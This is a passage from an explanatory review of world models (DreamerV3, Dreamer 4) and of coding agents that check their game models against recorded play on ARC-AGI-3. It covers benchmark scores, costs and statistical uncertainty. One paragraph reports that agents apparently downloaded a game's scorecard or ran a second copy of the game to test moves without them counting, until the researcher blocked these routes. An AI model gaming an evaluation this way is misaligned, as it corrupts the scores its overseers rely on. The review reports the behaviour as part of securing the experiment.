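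Squared error also explains why models produce blurred images when they are uncertain. If the latent state doesn't determine whether a cell is lit, and the cell is lit two-thirds of the time, the decoder minimizes its average error by predicting a brightness of ⅔, which the game never shows. Since every pixel has the same σ, a region's influence on the loss grows with its area, regardless of how much it matters to the task. One of DreamerV3's Minecraft frames contributes 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values, alongside a single reward.

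For inputs that are not images, such as the number of items a player carries, raw squared error would let the largest numbers dominate the loss. DreamerV3 therefore first compresses these inputs with symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into about 6.9 and leaves values near zero almost unchanged.

### Reconstructing a frame is not predicting it

During training, the decoder reconstructs frame t from a code that the encoder computed from that same frame. A sharp reconstruction therefore shows that the latent state kept the frame's contents, which is useful, but not that the model could have predicted them. In the extreme case of the lamp, a model can reconstruct every lamp correctly and still predict the next one no better than chance.

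The KL term trains the prediction. The estimate that uses the frame is usually called the posterior, and the prediction made without it is called the prior (*DreamTest*, 2026). When the model generates its own sequences, it receives no new frames and must rely on the prior. Researchers call this process imagination or, as in *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), dreaming.

In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built a test world in which a geometric shape appears in front of random video. Actions control the shape's form, size and colour, while its position is random at every step. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read these properties from DreamerV3's latent state just after it had seen a frame and again after 15 steps of imagination. The initial latent state encoded the shape's position almost exactly, even though the position was unpredictable.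 Information about the shape's form, which was predictable from the actions, largely disappeared during the 15 steps. The researchers designed this world to be hard for models that reconstruct everything, so the size of the failure may not carry over to cleaner tasks. But the result shows that a model can encode a fact well and then lose it during imagination.

Withholding frames from a world model tests how well it predicts them. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 five frames of a video and the full list of actions, and had it generate the next 45 frames without seeing any of them. They show the results for a maze, a four-legged robot and Minecraft. In such a test, the decoder's pictures show what the model predicts, because the codes for the withheld frames come from the prior.

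Exact replay checking is stricter still, as a comparison of the frames available to each model makes clear:

| Procedure | Frames the model has seen when it produces step t |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3's reconstruction loss | every frame up to and including t |
| DreamerV3's KL term | every frame up to t − 1 |
| DreamerV3's video test | the first five |
| Rodionov's replay check | the first |

The corridor model that never turns off a bar cell fails Rodionov's check at the third action. A Dreamer model with the same flaw could still reconstruct every observation perfectly, because its encoder would receive the dark cell at step 3 and correct the latent state. The missing rule would show up only as a jump in the KL term at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12.

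The KL term also scores only one step of prediction at a time, each starting from a latent state corrected by real frames. Small errors can therefore remain after training and accumulate when the model predicts many steps without real frames. If a model gets 99% of single steps right and never recovers from a mistake, it is still right about 86% of the time after 15 steps and about 64% of the time after 45.

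### Learning from imagined sequences

DreamerV3 uses its world model to train two more networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a latent state. Training starts from the latent states of recorded frames. For each of 15 steps, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor samples the next code. The reward and continuation predictors then estimate the step's reward and whether play continues. The decoder isn't used at this stage because no images are needed.

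Fifteen steps won't reach a distant goal, so the critic fills in the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual target, called the λ-return. With the continuation flag written in, it is

Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γĉₜ [ (1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ],

where vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next latent state, γ = 0.997 discounts later rewards slightly, and λ = 0.95 sets how much weight the imagined rewards get relative to the critic. At the last imagined step the critic's estimate stands in for the return.

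Suppose reaching cell 7 of the corridor gives a reward of 1, and the actor presses RIGHT twice from cell 5 in an imagined rollout. The second press wins and ends the game, so its return is 1. If the critic gives cell 6 a value of 0.4, the first press has a return of 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 1), or about 0.97. If the critic's estimate for cell 5 was 0.3, this return is much higher than expected, so the update makes RIGHT more likely there. The critic's estimate for cell 5 also moves towards 0.97.

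An agent could also use such a world model to plan as it acts. PlaNet, the earlier system that Dreamer's recurrent design comes from, did this from pixels.

This training can fail even when the world model is good. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that had learned four tasks in turn and forgotten one. The experimenters froze each agent's DreamerV3 world model and retrained only the actor, using imagined sequences from the forgotten task. The standard method restored the skill in none of the three runs, even after 20,000 updates. When the actor instead learned to imitate the better imagined sequences, it recovered the skill in all three runs within 7,500 updates. Three runs are few, but both methods used the same frozen model, so the difference must come from how the actor learned from it.

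### Does the agent need the reconstruction loss?

Three kinds of training signal can shape DreamerV3's latent state: reconstruction errors, errors in predicting reward and value, and the KL terms. Hafner and colleagues tested the first two on 14 varied tasks by comparing the full agent with two versions that each blocked some gradients. In one, the reward and value predictors were still trained to predict from the latent state, but their errors could no longer change how the encoder computed it. The other version blocked the gradients from reconstruction instead.

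The agent's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients. Removing them hurt performance much more than removing the reward and value gradients, though those also helped somewhat. Hafner and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a table of scores. They note that many earlier algorithms relied on reward and value alone.

This is fairly direct evidence that reconstruction helps an agent act, at least in this design. But the reconstruction gradients were removed without a replacement, so the agent had to build its latent state from rewards, values and the KL terms, and the KL terms alone favour codes that carry no information. The result leaves open whether another objective could work as well without reconstructing frames, as in existing decoder-free variants of Dreamer.

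Separate tests removed the techniques that keep training stable. Of these, the world model's KL objective, with its split into two losses and its threshold, mattered most on average. So the agent's performance also depended on the part of the loss that trains prediction.

In Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which took about nine days on one graphics processor with 64 copies of the game running. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found any. At the end of training, DreamerV3 still got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

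### What Dreamer 4 changed

Reconstruction needs no rewards, so Hafner and colleagues suggested that later versions of Dreamer could learn from large amounts of video before being given a task. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap did this with Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

Dreamer 4 separates reconstruction from prediction. One network, the tokenizer, first learns to compress frames and reconstruct them. Its loss is squared pixel error plus 0.2 times a perceptual loss, which compares two images by the features that another trained network extracts from them. During training, the tokenizer often has to fill in hidden patches, which can cover up to 90% of a frame. Then the designers freeze the tokenizer, and a second network learns to predict its compressed frames. Dreamer 4 drops the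 KL term, so nothing pushes the tokenizer to leave out what the second network can't predict.

The second network learns by removing noise. Let z₁ be the compressed version of the true frame and z₀ pure random noise. Training mixes them,

z̃ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τz₁,

with τ anywhere from 0 to 1, and the network has to recover z₁ from the mixture, the earlier frames and the actions. At τ = 0 this is real prediction, since the mixture contains nothing of the answer. Near τ = 1 the answer is almost fully visible. The loss gives the visible end up to ten times the weight, because there is less to learn from mixtures that are nearly all noise. A low training loss would therefore again be weak evidence of good prediction.

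To generate a frame, Dreamer 4 starts from noise and removes it in four steps. Ordinary models of this type may need 64. Dreamer 4 needs only four because it also learns to make one large step match two of its own smaller ones.

Hafner and colleagues used the model to generate 20-second videos and measured how far the videos' statistics were from those of real footage. All their changes together reduced this distance from 306 to 57. They also had a person play inside the model with a mouse and keyboard, attempting 16 tasks such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate large structures that the player hadn't built.

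The agent learned in three phases. After the world model had learned from video, it learned to copy the recorded players' actions and to predict rewards. Finally, the agent practised on imagined sequences, with a penalty for straying too far from the copied behaviour. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each version obtained an item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
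|---|---|---|---|
| Copies players, trained from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Copies players, starts from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Copies players, starts from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Same, plus imagined practice (Dreamer 4) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds without training in the real game, but it did so in only seven episodes (0.7%). The success rates for the iron pickaxe give a more reliable comparison. Starting from the world model raised the rate from 0.6% to 16.9% before any imagined practice, although the world model had also been trained on more of the footage. Imagined practice then raised the rate to 29.0%. The world model seems to have helped first by providing useful features and then by simulating the game for practice.

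When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video had a record of the players' actions, the model still achieved 85% of the fully labelled model's gain on one measure of picture accuracy and all of it on another.

Dreamer 4's model is still far from a copy of Minecraft. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes blur or change. Training it also took 256 to 1,024 specialized processors, which may be why several 2026 projects build on DreamerV3 instead. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, for instance, adds an estimate of how reliable each imagined state is. When two rooms of a maze changed, the estimate flagged both, while the original DreamerV3 flagged neither. In another maze test, an agent that acted on the estimate reached the goal at step 190, compared with step 362 for the original.

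## Do mismatch reports reveal features that an agent has overlooked?

Rodionov hoped, among other things, that exact replay would lead agents to visual clues they had missed by showing them which cells they had predicted incorrectly. How much this can help depends on what agents tend to miss.

### What agents overlook

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, including the reasoning they wrote as they played. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and then had a person check the findings. When the analysis was published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, so there were many mistakes to study.

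The most common error was to notice what an action did but not work out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to recreate a target picture shown at the top left. Opus 4.7 had seen one action rotate the container by step 4 and another apply paint by step 6, but it never combined the two to copy the target, and it scored 0%. In cn04, it discovered at step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which was the right idea. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was pursuing imaginary progress in the top row of the picture.

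The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout, and cd82 for a sand simulation.

Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. That mistake didn't matter on the first level, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them. There, Opus 4.7 wrongly decided that clicking on a target filled it, and never recovered.

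Replay checking would probably help with some of these errors more than others. A program based on Breakout would fail as soon as the game showed no bouncing ball. A program in which clicks teleport the character also makes a definite prediction about the next picture, so a replay might have exposed the mistake in ka59 on the first level. In cd82, however, Opus 4.7 was right about what the two actions did but had not worked out the goal. A program containing just those rules could match every picture, because the goal changes nothing on the screen until the player reaches it. If cd82 is typical of the most common error, checking for pixel mismatches would miss much of what these models got wrong.

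The analysis has weaknesses as evidence about the models themselves. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs in a mode designed to draw out explicit descriptions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that much of the later GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion on these games came from the test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. A similar problem may have affected the earlier models. Rodionov, who cites the analysis as motivation, also points out that it didn't compare agents with and without a testable world model, so it can't show that one would have prevented the errors.

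### What one wrong cell can mean

A mismatch report gives the step and the cell where a prediction failed. The agent still has to decide whether it drew the picture wrongly, got a rule wrong, or left out something hidden.

The bar in tu93, which shows what remains of a hidden move budget, illustrates how hard this can be. By the formula that Lehmann and colleagues give, a player with a budget of M moves who has used n of them sees

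round(64(M − n)/M)

lit cells. Suppose that an agent's model assumes M = 64, so that each move darkens one cell. The agent presses RIGHT and then UP. Its model predicts 62 lit cells, but the game shows 61. At least three explanations would account for the wrong cell:

- The renderer has failed to draw an object that covers the end of the bar.
- The rule for UP is wrong, and that key uses up two moves instead of one.
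- The hidden budget is smaller than 64, perhaps 51.

If an object is covering the cell, the cell might reappear when the object moves. The other two explanations can be much harder to separate. If the agent now presses only RIGHT and the budget is 51 moves, the bar shows 60, 59 and 58 cells after the third, fourth and fifth moves. It would show the same numbers if the budget were 64 and UP had cost two. The counts first differ after the sixth move, when the bar would show 56 cells with a budget of 51 and 57 with a budget of 64. The difference matters to a planner because the attempt would last 51 moves under the first explanation and 63 under the second.

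An agent that picks the wrong explanation can therefore pass the next few checks. It can also use Rodionov's override hook to patch the cell without choosing an explanation. In his prompt, Rodionov describes the resulting warning as a likely clue to the puzzle and lists the kinds of thing that may be missing, but the agent still has to work out which one is.

Mismatches are also more useful when the agent learns of them early. Rodionov gave his first agent the program that stopped a plan at the first wrong prediction, and told the agent to treat any such mismatch as a blocking error. In the follow-up study, the program was still in the folder, but none of the prompts mentioned it. An agent that didn't find it could mispredict the result of the second action in a long plan, carry out the rest anyway, and learn of the mismatch only when it next ran the replay.

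### Cases in which a mismatch helped

Neither of Rodionov's articles describes a specific case in which a mismatch led an agent to a mechanic it had missed. The clearest example is still from tu93, where Sarafian and colleagues' DreamTeam repaired its model after an attempt ended at an obstacle that the model had treated as harmless. That unexpected outcome was a much stronger hint than a wrong colour in one cell, but the agent used up an attempt to get it.

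An agent can find a mechanic by searching its record, without any mismatch. Lehmann and colleagues show a run of their Tycho system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, on cd82, the painting game that Opus 4.7 failed to beat. At the start of level 5, the agent searched its stored transitions for changes to the picture. In the matches, which came from levels 2 and 4, the brush stamped its colour into the same three-by-four-cell region of the canvas, and each stamp also changed one cell of a counter. The agent had no failed prediction to explain when it ran this search. Tycho provides an exact, searchable record even to agents that maintain no executable model.

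These anecdotes show that both routes to a discovery are possible, but not how often either one works, or how many mismatches led an agent to pursue something trivial. Rodionov suggests that agents without the checking programs may sometimes notice the decisive clue on their own, or write their own checks when they are unsure. He did not test this, but it could help explain why the checking programs helped less than he expected.

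Rodionov's data may allow a better answer. He required every agent to keep a log of its hypotheses and to write a report after each level listing useful clues, difficult observations and false hypotheses. He has released the complete files. A researcher could list each game's important mechanics, count how often an agent first mentioned one just after a mismatch, and compare this with how soon agents without the checker found the same mechanics.

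### OPINE-World and missing distinctions

Rodionov largely leaves the agent to work out what a mismatch means. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a more organised search for the missing feature.

Their system has an extractor, a program that turns each picture into records of objects, with types, properties and relations. Other programs predict how the records will change and what reward will follow. The comparator checks these predictions against the records extracted from the next picture, not against its pixels. If s is the set of records before action a, s′ the set extracted afterwards and r the recorded reward, the test requires

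V(T(s, a)) = V(s′) and R(s, a, s′) = r,

where T predicts the next records, R predicts the reward, and V selects the fields to compare.

The agent therefore doesn't have to account for all 4,096 cells, but the comparator cannot detect changes in anything the extractor omits. If the extractor for the corridor game recorded only the player, the bar could go dark without causing a mismatch in the records. The system can revise its extractor, but something other than a mismatch would have to prompt it to include the bar. Tycho allows a similar omission because its check ignores any cells the renderer leaves undetermined. A model of tu93 that left out the whole 64-cell bar would still cover 98.4% of the picture, but Tycho reports the coverage, so the agent can at least see that something is missing.

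When a prediction fails, OPINE-World stops the current plan and briefly collects related counterexamples. In the corridor, the first dark bar cell might suggest that entering cell 3 darkens the bar. If the agent then moves back and forth and sees another bar cell go dark at the sixth action, the two events together suggest that the bar depends on the number of actions taken. A language model given both examples when it rewrites the program is less likely to choose the wrong rule. The extra actions still count towards the agent's score, so collecting them helps only if it prevents mistakes that would use up more actions later.

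Courtis and colleagues use a second signal as well, which they call ontology error. An ontology in this sense is the set of object types and distinctions that a model recognises. The system records what each action has done to each type of object in each context. Since the games are deterministic, two different effects in what looks like the same situation mean that the model is overlooking some distinction. For each group of observations, the system estimates the probability of an effect e as

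q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n),

where C(e) is how often the effect has occurred, n is the number of observations and m is the number of possible effects. It then computes

η = H(q) / log m,

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. A value of η near 1 means that the effects are still close to unpredictable.

Suppose the corridor player has taken nine actions, with LEFT and RIGHT counted as the same action for simplicity. The bar lost a cell three times and stayed the same six times, so the estimated probabilities are 4/11 and 7/11, and η is about 0.95. OPINE-World ranks mixed groups like this one by nη, which is about 8.5 here, and asks a language model to find a distinction that separates the effects in the highest-ranked groups. If the language model proposes "every third action", the observations split into three in which the bar lost a cell and six in which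 it didn't. η falls to 0.72 for the first group and 0.54 for the second, and the total of nη falls to about 5.4. These values don't fall to zero because the formula treats a handful of consistent observations as weak evidence.

The system then gives each group a priority for further testing:

1 − (count of the most common effect) / (1 + n).

This is 0.25 for the three observations and 0.14 for the six, so the less tested rule ranks higher. Without the new distinction, the priority for the whole group would have been 0.40. The agent therefore prioritizes effects it cannot explain, followed by those it has seen too rarely to trust.

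Unlike a mismatch, this signal doesn't require the program to make a wrong prediction. It also gives the agent something to try when the program contains no route to a reward. When there is such a route, the agent follows it to test its guess about the goal. If it gets no reward, it has a counterexample to that guess, which is what Opus 4.7 lacked in cd82. Hunches too vague for code, such as that some colour affects how an object behaves, stay in written notes. In tests on one demanding game, g50t, keeping these notes reduced the actions, rewrites and text that the system needed early on.

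With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.40 on the 25 public games and completed 20 of them, while the language model alone scored 1.5. This difference provides little evidence about mismatch reports, because the full system also adds memory, code, planning and several cooperating agents. When Courtis and colleagues removed the part that tracks uncertain effects, the score fell by 20.24 points, to about 58, which suggests more specifically that directing an agent towards gaps in its model can help a lot. But that part guides exploration, and the comparator stayed in place, so the result doesn't measure how much mismatch reports contribute. Tycho reached 88.49 with the same language model and no comparable statistics, so a high score doesn't require such guidance.

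### Tunnel vision

Rodionov's verification agent could still get badly stuck. With GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, it scored only 4.76 on the game r111 and left five of the six levels unsolved. The first level carries 1/21 of the weight in a six-level game, so an agent that efficiently completes only that level scores 4.76.

The verification agent was capable of playing this game, since it scored 47.62, 85.93 and 100 with the three other combinations of language model and effort. Agents without the checking programs also did well with GPT-5.5 at the same effort as in the failed run. The one that kept only a written description of the game scored 90.56, and the one that wrote and simplified a program scored 100. Rodionov concludes that the failure was probably specific to that run and calls it tunnel vision.

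In another run, the verification agent took 1,008 actions to complete the first level of sk48, for which the human baseline is 61. A level completed that slowly earns about 0.4 points out of 100. Rodionov discarded the run because the host computer had restarted partway through the set of 25 games. His rule was to repeat the whole set after any such failure, so that he wouldn't selectively replace the slow runs. In the repeat, the same type of agent completed every level of sk48 and scored 65.17.

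In his first study, Rodionov had suggested that such failures may occur because an agent that has built a wrong model keeps refining it and planning with it instead of considering alternatives. He proposed having the agent track competing hypotheses and choose actions that could disprove its current model. He also suggested letting several agents build models in parallel, with only one allowed to act in the game.

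Requiring a program to match the record may do little to help an agent escape this trap. Suppose an agent playing the corridor game believes the aim is to keep moving between cells 0 and 3 until the bar is empty. Its program has the correct rules for movement, the bar and the twelve-action limit. Every attempt fails, and the program reproduces every picture and the final "game over". After ten such attempts the agent has used 120 actions, plus the restarts, and the replay still passes. The program lacks only the rule that reaching cell 7 wins, and the record can't expose that omission until the agent goes there.

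A model that already reproduces every failed attempt produces no further mismatches to learn from, so repeating the same failures adds to the record without exposing errors in the model. This is an inference from how the replay check works, and it may not apply to the runs on r111 and sk48, because Rodionov doesn't report whether their models were passing the check at the time. The agent knows that it keeps losing, but the check counts a correctly predicted loss as a success.

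### Asking the agent what it has missed

Rodionov's next version of the verification agent, version 1.5, brought back a prompt from his original system. This prompt is triggered by a lack of progress instead of by mismatches. Whenever an attempt ends, the controller counts the actions the agent has taken on the level since it last received the prompt. If there are more than 50, the controller sends the prompt again before restarting the level.

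The prompt tells the agent that its trouble is a strong sign that it is missing something important, because every level should be solvable in one attempt. On the first level the prompt stresses simple visual cues, and on later levels it asks what the world model may lack. On every level the agent must analyse its earlier attempts, identify what it may have missed, form a new hypothesis and explain what it will try next. The prompt could help the corridor player above, whose model has no failed prediction to repair. But the controller sends it only after a failed attempt, so an agent that wanders for hundreds of actions without losing would never receive it.

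With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the average score rose from 74.78 for the original verification agent to 82.01 for version 1.5. The number of unsolved levels fell from twelve to nine, still spread over five games. Rodionov does not present this as a measure of the prompt's effect, because version 1.5 also had a faster game client and he didn't test the two changes separately.

Chance is also a problem, because each version played each game only once. The score on r111 rose from 4.76 to 82.49, which accounts for 3.1 points of the 7.2-point gain in the average score. Rodionov had already judged the low score to be a fluke, so a second run of the old version might well have made up much of that difference. Across the 25 games, twelve scores rose, six fell and seven stayed the same. The largest fall was on wa30, from 92.70 to 43.73.

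Rodionov later gave the same prompt to both the verification agent and the agent that keeps only a written description. Both agents had it in every run, so those runs can't show its effect either. They do show that an agent can be asked what it has overlooked without an executable world model or a replay check.

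## Does exact replay checking make coding agents play better?

Rodionov's follow-up study, run in June and July 2026, is the most direct test of this question. It is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what they contribute. Four versions of his agent played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and the version with replay checking got the highest average score in all four settings he tried. But its lead was sometimes tiny, and it also had several other advantages, so the ranking alone can't show that replay checking was responsible.

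### The four agents

Each agent has everything the previous one has, plus something more:

- The textual agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The executable agent must also maintain a program that simulates the game and code that plans with it, organised however it likes.
- The simplification agent has the same instructions, but the controller regularly prompts it to make its program simpler and more general.
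- The verification agent gets those prompts too. It must write its model in the four fixed parts, and it starts with templates, the replay checker and other helper programs.

In the corridor game, the textual agent might write down that the bar loses a cell every third action and plan from that note. All four agents have Python, so it can also write a quick script to search for a route, and it can reuse the script later because its conversation continues through the whole game. Comparing the first two agents therefore tests whether it helps to require the agent to keep a program up to date, not whether code is useful.

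The simplification prompts are based on an argument from Rodionov's first study. After a few observations, many programs fit the record, and a useful one captures the regularities compactly enough to support planning. Suppose a corridor program lists 3, 6 and 9 as the steps when a bar cell goes out. It fits a record of nine actions but predicts no change at step 12. If the agent replaces the list with the rule "every third action", the program also predicts step 12 correctly.

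Rodionov ran each agent with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two reasoning effort settings, "high" and "xhigh". Each of the 16 combinations played each game once, for 400 runs in total. Agents could take up to 1,500 actions on a level, while the largest human baseline for any level is 578. The median run took almost four and a half hours, and the longest took 53 hours.

Rodionov also had to keep the agents from cheating. In an earlier, less secure setup, one agent appears to have downloaded a scorecard for its game, and another appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without them counting. He found that simpler agents were more likely to exploit such gaps. That could have biased the ablation in their favour, so he hid the games' names, cut off general internet access and blocked second copies.

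### What the scores show

The table gives the average RHAE, with the number of unsolved levels (out of 183) in brackets.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
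| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The verification agent had the highest score and the fewest unsolved levels in every row. From top to bottom, it led the simplification agent by 8.56, 0.62, 7.29 and 1.69 points.

The largest of those leads, 8.56 points over the simplification agent, probably overstates what verification contributed. Three games, ar25, m0r0 and tr87, account for 8.1 of those points. The simplification agent scored 36, 0 and 47 on them, while the textual agent scored 100, 71 and 89 without a replay check. In this setting, the lead therefore seems to come mainly from the simplification agent's poor results. The verification agent led the textual agent by 5.00 points.

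The verification agent's lead over the simplification agent was smallest with GPT-5.4 at xhigh. It completed 14 more levels but scored only 0.62 points higher, partly because it used too many actions on some games. For example, both agents completed every level of vc33, but the simplification agent scored 100 and the verification agent 34.82.

Requiring the agent to write a program without supplying checks lowered the score in three of the four settings. The executable agent's score differed from the textual agent's by −0.62, +4.05, −7.69 and −2.81 points. The first difference is practically a tie, but the last two, both with GPT-5.5, are harder to dismiss. Rodionov suggests that writing a simulator diverted effort from solving the game.

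The simplification prompts raised the executable agent's score by 8.38, 7.19 and 3.39 points in the three stronger settings and lowered it by 2.94 in the weakest. Rodionov had expected that repeated rewriting might hurt an agent that did not yet have a stable model of the game. With GPT-5.5, though, the prompts did little more than recover the points the agent had lost by having to write a program, bringing it within 0.6 points of the textual agent at both effort levels.

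The choice of model and effort level often mattered more than the choice of agent. Averaged over the four agents, moving from high to xhigh effort added about 14 points, and moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24. With the same model and effort level, the best and worst agents were between 5 and 14.5 points apart.

### What the gains cost

Rodionov measured computing costs in "cost tokens". A token is a word or part of a word, and models charge different prices for text they read and text they write. His formula converts everything to the price of one written token:

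C = (cached input)/60 + (new input)/6 + output.

Cached input is text that the model has recently processed and can reuse cheaply. An agent that reads 60 million cached tokens and 6 million new ones and writes 1 million uses 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 million cost tokens. The totals for all 25 games, to the nearest million, were:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
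| GPT-5.4, high | 81 | 66 | 127 | 148 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 98 | 104 | 177 | 204 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 63 | 54 | 138 | 205 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 68 | 74 | 163 | 222 |

The verification agent used 1.82 to 3.26 times as many cost tokens as the textual agent. Most of the increase came from the simplification prompts, which roughly doubled the cost tokens used to maintain a program. Requiring agents to write a program did not consistently increase cost tokens.

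Raising the effort setting gained points with far fewer extra cost tokens than adding verification did. With GPT-5.5, moving the textual agent from high to xhigh effort added 13.66 points for about 5 million extra cost tokens, while switching from the textual to the verification agent at high effort added 6.79 points for about 142 million. With GPT-5.4, the textual agent at xhigh scored slightly higher than the verification agent at high and used about a third fewer cost tokens. Raising effort first is therefore the better use of a limited token budget. Verification may still help at the maximum effort setting, but with GPT-5.5 at xhigh it added only 2.27 points over the textual agent and used more than three times as many cost tokens.

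These figures are better for comparing agents than for predicting a bill, because Rodionov used flat-rate subscriptions. When he tried paying by the token, the system reused much less cached text and cost about five times what he had projected.

### The follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol

Rodionov then tested the textual and verification agents with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the xhigh setting and a higher one called "max". Both agents used the same updated software, including version 1.5's prompt for agents in trouble, so comparing them with each other is fair. Comparing their scores with the earlier ones would mix the effects of the model and the software.

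| Agent and effort | RHAE | Unsolved levels | Game actions | Cost tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | not reported | 32.32 |
| Verification, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

The human baselines for all 183 levels total 17,135 actions. At max effort, the textual agent completed every level with 41% fewer actions in total, without having to maintain a program, simplify it or replay the record. Rodionov concludes that an agent can complete the public games efficiently without any of these three requirements, at least with this model at this setting.

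The verification agent still scored higher, by 6.63 points at xhigh and 2.80 at max. Most of the xhigh difference, about 5.4 points, comes from two games that the textual agent failed to finish. Most of the max difference, about 2.0 points, comes from the textual agent's slow play on one game, su15.

The verification agent scored 100 on 23 of the 25 games at each effort level, which left little room to measure an improvement. It lost points on two games at xhigh and a different pair at max. This looks more like ordinary variation between runs than a persistent weakness, but one run per game is too few to be sure.

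### Could the differences be due to chance?

The study ran each agent only once per game, so it can't measure how much an agent's score would vary between runs of the same game. The variation is probably large. In the current version of Rodionov's May 2026 study, his first agent scored 58.12 and completed 15 games with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and scored 41.29 and completed 8 with GPT-5.4. The ablation's verification agent scored 65.64 and 39.16 in the same two settings. But with GPT-5.4, the first agent scored 100 on ft09 and the verification agent scored 14.29, while on m0r0 the first agent scored 0.01 and the verification agent scored 85.83.

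Some of those swings may come from differences between the two agents, but one bad run can change an average by more than these leads. Tunnel vision lowered the verification agent's score on r111. If it had scored 100 there, as the simplification agent did, its lead with GPT-5.5 at xhigh would have been 5.50 points instead of 1.69.

The published scores for individual games allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. There are 100 matched pairs, 25 games in each of four settings. The verification agent outscored the simplification agent in 55 of them, scored lower in 37 and tied in 8, for an average lead of 4.5 points. To estimate the standard error, one can average each game's difference over the four settings and then see how much the 25 averages vary. Their standard deviation is about 18.2, which gives

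standard error = 18.2/√25 ≈ 3.6.

The 95% range for the lead therefore runs from about −3 to 12 points. The same calculation for the verification and textual agents gives a lead of 6.8 points, with a range from just below zero to about 14. If the public games are a fair sample of games of this kind, the average benefit of verification could plausibly be zero or quite large.

However, the verification agent came first in all four settings, which is evidence that its design is better. If the four designs were equally good and the settings were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, or (1/4)⁴. The verification agent was also the closest to Rodionov's original agent, so he did not single it out after seeing that it had won. But the settings are not fully independent, because they use the same 25 games, and a design that happens to suit those games will benefit in every setting.

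Verification seems to suit some games better than others. The verification agent beat both the textual and simplification agents on s5i5 in all four settings, and lost to both on vc33 in all four. With 25 games, a few such streaks would occur by chance. But if they reflect real differences, the size of the benefit depends on which games a test includes. Overall, verification as Rodionov packaged it probably helped on the public games, but the study can't establish how much.

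### Was it the replay check?

Even if we were certain that the verification agent plays better than the simplification agent, exact replay might not be the reason, because the two agents differ in several ways. The verification agent has fixed interfaces and templates, so it doesn't have to invent a structure for its code. It also has programs that display pictures, reconstruct past states and run the planner from any point in a recorded attempt. Any of these could help an agent that never checked its pictures against the record.

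Rodionov acknowledges that he can't attribute the advantage to replay alone. A clearer test would be to give another agent the same interfaces, templates and planning tools but remove the comparison with recorded pictures. The difference in performance between that agent and the verification agent would show what the comparison adds.

Rodionov also did not test verification without the simplification prompts. He lists this as a missing comparison, along with a textual agent that must simplify its notes. In the weakest setting, an agent that had to design its own interfaces scored lower with the simplification prompts. They may have lowered the verification agent's score too, or the fixed interfaces and replay checks may have made rewriting safe by showing when a simpler program no longer fitted the record.

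The verification agent's lead might also come partly from extra computation on each game. It used 16% to 49% more cost tokens than the simplification agent, and every agent in the study did better at a higher effort setting. An experiment could test this by giving the agents equal token budgets and letting the textual agent use its surplus to reread the record or reconsider its plan.

Finally, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after the public games came out, so both models' training data may include material about the games. Hiding the games' names makes this material harder to recall, but a model might still recognise a game from its pictures. Since the competing agents used the same model, this does not obviously favour one design. But it could shrink the differences between the agents, because an agent whose model has already learned a game's rules has less need for a tool to discover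 them.

### Where ARC-AGI-3 stands now

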